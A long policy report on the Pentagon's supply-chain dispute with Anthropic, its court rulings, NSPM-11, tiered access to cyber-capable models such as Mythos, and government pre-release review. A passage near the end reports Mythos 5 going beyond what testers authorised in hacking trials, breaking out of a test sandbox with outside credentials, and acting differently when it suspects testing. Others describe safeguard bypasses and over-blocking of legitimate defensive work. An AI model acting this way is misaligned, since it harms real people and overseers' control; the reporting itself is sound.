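Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the department didn't seem to mind these limits. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for IL4 and IL5. A month later the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

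The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted the right to deploy it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

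At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second its product as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

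The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The contractor ban could have affected a large part of American business. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) had cited Anthropic's figure that eight of the ten biggest US companies used Claude.

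Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explain the second ruling and how it differs from the first.

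| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First order | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
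| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

The two rulings on the designation can both be correct because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system, and Judge Rita Lin held that this didn't describe Anthropic. The 2018 act, which the appeals court applied, also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that building restrictions into a model through training counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. The judges' conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile, because they explain the same government decision differently.

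In a March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped the claim that the company could tamper with a deployed copy during the litigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training, the possibility of updates, and tasks that Claude had refused. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a critical system might "fail to engage" as expected.

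Parts of that evidence look thin. The refusals described in the California case came from the CDC's commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix them. Amodei had also told the department that his company didn't object to the overseas operation. But any supplier could train its next model to refuse certain military tasks, and tests might miss the refusals if they were rare. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

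The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broader measures, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials supported the request. The government opposed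 it on 18 November, and the court doesn't seem to have decided yet.

### Eight suppliers in place of one

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on IL6 networks, which handle Secret data, and IL7 networks, which are for the most highly classified systems. The companies were SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said the department had learned that relying on any single partner was irresponsible.

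The May announcement confirms the agreements, but not that the products were authorised or in use. It states that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' AI as approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some firms were still finalising details. DefenseScoop couldn't establish whether all eight had full authorisation. The department did not disclose start dates or payments.

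Most of the public evidence of actual use comes from Michael's remarks to reporters in September and a television interview with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, which Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* describes. Michael and Sankar both have an interest in presenting the change as a success.

| Company | Main contribution | Public evidence of classified use |
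|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's models | Michael said Maven users had tried newer versions |
| SpaceX | Grok | Michael said Maven users found it much faster |
| Google | Gemini | Sankar named Google's models among Claude's replacements |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight models | Sankar named its Nemotron model |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | None apparent |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Secure clouds | All sold clouds for classified work before May, but little is public about work under the new agreements |

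Moving off Claude took longer than the order allowed. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran. The Marine Corps moved early; an officer told Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the department was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

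On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and said Maven had switched months earlier. The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. However, TVN24 reports that people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude for research and intelligence analysis only a week before, and that it had supported operations against Iran.

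A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model is simple, but that people then have to rework everything they built around the old one. For instance, an instruction that makes Claude return a list of coordinates might make another model return a paragraph, which the mapping software can't read. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal showed such systems are not plug-and-play.

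Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations. Neither seems to have published test results. Having several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind or withdraws, and Kahn adds that users learn more about a model's weaknesses when they can compare its answers with another's. But it also multiplies the testing, since four models that each get a new version every three months would give testers 16 versions a year to check.

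The department may still use Claude for some purposes. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the department didn't use Claude for war activities, supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, which doesn't rule out other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring despite the ban.

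### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets rules for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. They must make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay" and buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent them from using an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording doesn't make clear whether the government could approve a company's ability to disable a system or only to modify one.

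A copy of the weights on government hardware would meet most of this requirement, but a service on the developer's own computers would be harder to defend. The rule's effect on a contractual usage limit is less clear, since such a limit doesn't stop the software from working. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell, in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, reads the instruction to end contracts as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, although the text doesn't mention such limits.

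The main tasks had two deadlines, 90 and 120 days after signature.

| Due in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing centres and an AI test range |
| 3 October | Change purchasing rules so that agencies can quickly add models from several suppliers |
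| 3 October | Start shared exchanges of data and models that agencies can reach from separate networks |
| 3 October | Submit standard test methods and a joint security strategy for White House review |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with AI companies to protect their models from theft and copying |

By early December, no public report seems to have confirmed that agencies met any of these deadlines. They may have met some without public confirmation, because the annex is secret and White House officials receive the test methods before anyone decides whether to publish them.

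The exchanges could save a lot of work if one agency can take a model that another has already tested and moved onto a secret network. The receiving agency would still need its own authorisation. If the first agency had trained the model on its own reports, the receiving agency would also have to check whether its analysts had a need to know the information in them.

NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid. The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this lip service. These provisions don't address Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that is lawful because the law hasn't caught up.

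### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that voters can hold a president responsible for a war but can't vote out a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a brief arguing that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk to operations even without meaning any harm. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's practical objection that Anthropic's two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Michael claims that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the department call them in real time to request exceptions, but an officer whose base is under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond.

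Michael has since described the limits more broadly, complaining in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Neither is among the two limits Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations, so he may have meant its ordinary commercial terms.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. He based his case on the company's knowledge of its product. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows some of the ways it fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may break. The argument about surveillance is that "lawful" may be too weak a test. An agency might lawfully hold records on millions of Americans that it never had enough staff to read, but a model could read them all.

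Neither position solves the problem of enforcement. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, so its ban on mass surveillance depended on officials reporting their own violations. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A developer can train a model to refuse, but that possibility worried the appeals court. Such training also works poorly against surveillance, because a model that receives a list of names and phone records can't tell whether a judge has approved the search.

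The government has a persuasive claim to the final word during an operation. But that doesn't mean a supplier must agree to every lawful use in advance or lose unrelated business, since the department can buy from someone else, as it did. A law passed by Congress would probably limit surveillance of Americans better than a contract clause, particularly if inspectors with security clearances could read the logs that the developer can't.

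## Access tiers that AI developers run for their strongest models

Once a copy of Claude is on a classified network, Anthropic can no longer see how people use it. Most customers have hosted access instead, so the developer can decide what each customer may do with the model and tighten the limits later. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this control to offer their strongest models at several tiers. Their main aim is to let defenders use a model's hacking skills without helping criminals.

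### One set of weights, several tiers

A developer can create tiers without changing the model's weights. It can vary who may log in, from anyone with a credit card to a few named employees of a power company. It can also loosen its safeguard classifiers for one customer while leaving them unchanged for everyone else. These classifiers are separate automatic checks that block risky requests or send them to a weaker model.

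Access also depends on the product through which a customer uses the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can run Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. They can use the latest Mythos this way without passing the checks required for direct access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is presumably because a scanner gives them less room for misuse than an open chat window would.

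By contrast, limits that a developer builds into a model during training apply in every tier. While training version 5.2, Anthropic held back the model's progress in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, and customers can't recover that progress by applying for a higher tier.

### From GPT-2 to hosted tiers

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights, followed by larger versions in May and August. It published the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave OpenAI time to watch for harm, but it couldn't take back any version it had published.

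Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described a scale of six release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights and fully open. Toby Shevlane had argued in *Structured Access* (2022) for the middle of that range, where people can use a model but can't copy it. The tiers of 2026 all fall in that middle range, but they also separate customers, so two who send the same request through the same interface can get different answers.

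### Project Glasswing

Mythos became public knowledge in March 2026, partly because Anthropic had accidentally published a draft blog post about it. In the draft, Anthropic warned of models that could exploit software flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Fortune (2026). On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make that version generally available. It wanted better safeguards before offering models of this class to everyone.

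Selected organisations received the preview through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for securing critical software before attackers had similar tools. About 150 organisations had access early on, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. In early June Anthropic widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the programme favoured very large organisations.

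Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied figures. This is good evidence that early access helped defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence of how much safer they are, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody patches it.

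### Fable for everyone and Mythos for verified users

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model that the company released under two names on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and replaced the preview for Glasswing members. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a government directive and later restored them.

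Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, users of version 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities but could not develop exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Partly for that reason, false alarms fell by 60%.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names still refer to the same underlying model. The table shows how Fable 5.2 handles the two main restricted subjects.

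| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What Fable 5.2 blocks | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and some searches for flaws in compiled programs | Most research tasks |
| Model that answers instead | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fall in blocked requests since Fable 5.1 | About 60% | About 40% |
| How to apply for looser limits | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |

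Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55% in early testing. If nearly all blocks concerned these two subjects, about three-quarters of the old ones must have been for cybersecurity, since three-quarters of 60% plus a quarter of 40% is 55%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks alone doesn't show this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

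Anthropic probably uses an older model to answer the blocked cybersecurity questions because handing them to a model as capable as the newer Opus 5.5 would achieve little. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off, about 150 fewer. Most of Anthropic's own applications switch models automatically, but its *Claude Fable 5.2* tells programmers who build on the model to set up the switch themselves.

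### How security teams qualify

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that had loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's launch post mentions only organisations as applicants for Mythos, but the detailed rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* also admit individuals to the lowest tier.

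| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
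| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence that they do this work professionally. A testing company can show, for example, that it has recently received credit for reporting a flaw. A government team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as its members' professional certificates.

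Anthropic also sets rules for account security, since a stolen login would give a criminal its owner's access. Defense Access requires customers to use a second login step and to replace their software keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second step must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The higher tiers already require more, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. If a customer in either of these tiers exceeds its user limit, all its teams lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

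Even Specialized Access keeps some limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in all three tiers. The biology safeguards stay on, so a bank's security team that has Mythos for hacking tests still can't use it for most biology research. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems, and a security company needs separate permission to use the model for clients.

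Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under different access tiers on ten challenges that require a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Changing only the tier, from unverified to Red Team Access, therefore raised the success rate from zero to 68%. The four successes under Defense Access could mean that the safeguards let through some operations meant for the higher tier, or that those operations needed only steps that defenders are allowed to take.

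### Mythos in AWS GovCloud

On 30 November Anthropic extended the programme to AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government agencies and regulated companies. The ordinary tier had arrived on 1 September, as announced in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). GovCloud is the first region where approved customers may use Mythos on work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

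On an ordinary cloud, a foreign engineer maintaining the computers might be able to read controlled data, which could count as an unlicensed export. Amazon staffs GovCloud with US citizens to avoid this. The contractor in the invented radar example could therefore ask Mythos to look for security flaws in the version of the simulation that contains the export-controlled aircraft file. The threat file would have to stay out because it is Secret and GovCloud is not a classified network.

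Booz Allen, a large government contractor that took part in Glasswing, reported that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. The company estimated that a larger team would have needed several months without the model.

GovCloud customers must pass the cyber verification and meet other conditions to get Mythos, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026) reports. One of these conditions may concern stored data. Anthropic normally wants its staff to be able to review safety alerts, but the Amazon service that carries Claude doesn't yet support this. For now, Anthropic admits customers of that service only if they already have an exemption from its data-retention rules. Verified customers also get looser safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

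The GovCloud tier solves an export-control problem, but an agency still needs an authorisation to operate before it connects its own systems. The Pentagon can also still use its supply-chain designation to keep Claude out of defence contractors' work for the department. Some of the most obvious customers may therefore be able to use Mythos only on controlled data from other projects, such as a rocket for a commercial satellite company.

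### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April it added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red. In security, a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it with permission, so the division probably resembles the one between Anthropic's two lower tiers.

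Individuals and organisations can both apply. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security skills and planned defensive work, and it considers whether the applicant would help other defenders. For individuals, an outside company, Persona, helps check a government ID, and Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

OpenAI's login rule for individuals is stricter than Anthropic's current rule for its lowest tier. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. SecurityBrief reports that members without a passkey return to the ordinary level of access. OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

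Anthropic lists the same Opus and Sonnet models that other customers use, with looser safeguards, and adds Mythos. OpenAI has instead offered members separately named models. In its help pages, OpenAI now treats an early one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a legacy product. Anthropic's benchmark results for version 5.2 include a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is probably also for approved users.

### How these tiers differ from classification levels

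An access tier determines what a model will do for a particular user, while a classification level applies to information. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, so an official who classified the weights file would have to give both the same level. A higher tier also does not entitle a user to enter more sensitive data.

Verification partly resembles the clearance system. The identity check replaces part of the background investigation, and the description of the applicant's work serves as a kind of need to know. But Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, while a Top Secret clearance typically takes months. A check that quick can establish who somebody is, but it can't reveal much about whether a foreign government is paying them.

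The developer can make up for some of this by monitoring use and withdrawing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This is more like revoking an authorisation to operate than recalling a released program, because the service stops at once. However, users keep the answers they have already received and can still use any working exploit among them.

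Tiers also change much faster than classification levels, which often stay the same for years. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped general users from searching for vulnerabilities, then allowed it again by the start of September. Frequent changes make sense when competitors are releasing similar models, since blocking something people can easily do elsewhere protects nobody.

The comparison with security classification is weakest on accountability. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic, and there is no equivalent of the interagency panel that hears classification appeals. Anthropic also earns money from the customers it admits, which gives it a reason to admit more, although a serious attack by a verified customer would badly damage its business.

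### Where the tiers have failed

Unapproved people seem to have gained access within weeks of the first launch. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Mythos Preview through the systems of one of Anthropic's suppliers, and the company said it was investigating. In June US authorities were reportedly concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The second report describes a suspicion, and neither shows that anyone stole the weights. Still, access lists depend on the reliability of the approved organisations and their suppliers. Short-lived keys help protect against stolen logins but do much less against an employee who misuses valid credentials.

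Checking the user also doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within its instructions. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had authorised in nine of 43 trials of its hacking skills, affecting real people and organisations. Mythos 5.2 seems better. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, where most tasks were possible only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, the 5.2 models suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so they might behave worse in real use.

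Defenders complain, by contrast, that the safeguards stop legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios at the June launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* gives an example from version 5.1. Fable had set up a user's account with a cloud company, but when the user asked it to log in to a server there, the safeguards treated the request as high-risk and passed it to Opus 4.8. The figure of 5% of sessions at launch understates the problem for security staff because it is an average across all users, including those who use the model for tasks such as writing letters or planning holidays. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may block even verified users from work their tier allows.

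Some people couldn't get access at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and the company still had given no date for a formal application process. The October programme addressed much of this complaint by publishing its criteria and opening the lowest tier to individuals. Independent testers still can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled, and a small testing company without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

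Automated checks can also reject people for no clear reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user described passing the identity check and then being told that either OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't take the case further. The user said Anthropic had approved them immediately. This is one unconfirmed complaint, and OpenAI may have had a reason for the rejection, but the user had no way to find out what it was.

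## Government control over who gets a new model first

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which customers could use their strongest models first. That month, the US government set up a voluntary review by executive order and issued an export-control letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its biological capabilities.

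The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures a model's skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that helps protect civilian networks) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, judges each model, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the final say on each model.

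A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will count as covered. If so, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The agencies must protect the developer's secrets during that time. The developer and the government choose the partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

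The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can then have the model before the public gets it. If a developer gave agencies a model on 1 September, its partners could have it on 1 October, but the public might get it two weeks later or the following January.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the people the agencies must consult.

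The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This is narrower than a ban on government control, because officials keep any powers they have under other laws. The president probably couldn't have created a licensing system by order alone. Just Security argues that he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

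The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order, which doesn't define a covered model and relies on existing budgets. The review could also miss dangers if a major developer doesn't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

### What CAISI does and what the NSA does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public access to the results.

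CAISI has tested what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It can tell officials that a model is dangerous, but the order gives it no power to designate models. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it gives Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

The NSA formally makes the decision. It is qualified to do so because its staff break into foreign networks and know attack methods that no public test includes. But the agency also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Hickok objects to an intelligence agency helping to decide which outside organisations get early access to the most capable models.

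Both of the summer's disputes came before the benchmark was due. In each of them, the testing that became public was CAISI's.

### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

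| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Letter arrives and Anthropic shuts off both models (day 0) | |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations (day 14) | Preview opens to about 20 organisations (day 0) |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls (day 18) | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 (day 19) | |
| 8 July | | Limits reported lifted (day 12) |
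| 9 July | | Planned public launch (day 13) |

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The dispute turned out to be about Amazon researchers who had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who gave the fullest version of the government's case. Sacks said that the flaw was grave, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

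Anthropic described the finding as minor. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. It later reported that eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the most serious result. If that is right, the letter denied foreign users very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government does not seem to have published any of its evidence.

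In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, answered a House committee's questions about the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting because of a phone call and said the bureau had relied on an evaluation of the risks. He also said the letter had not gone through a review by several departments, because none was required. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer does not show whether CAISI had examined the flaw before the letter went out.

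According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This testing may have come after the letter, since it would be odd for CAISI to rate the old safeguards so highly if its findings had also justified the letter.

The first concession came after two weeks. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that a letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, therefore came back before Fable, which had stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, since they could check a list of 100 organisations but not Fable's hundreds of millions of users.

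Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for research. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

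### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

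The preview began on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, around 20 companies took part, each approved by the government. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it hadn't expected officials to approve individual customers. OpenAI itself wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

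CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The limits had reportedly ended by 8 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cited a source who said the administration had given the company permission. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing is voluntary.

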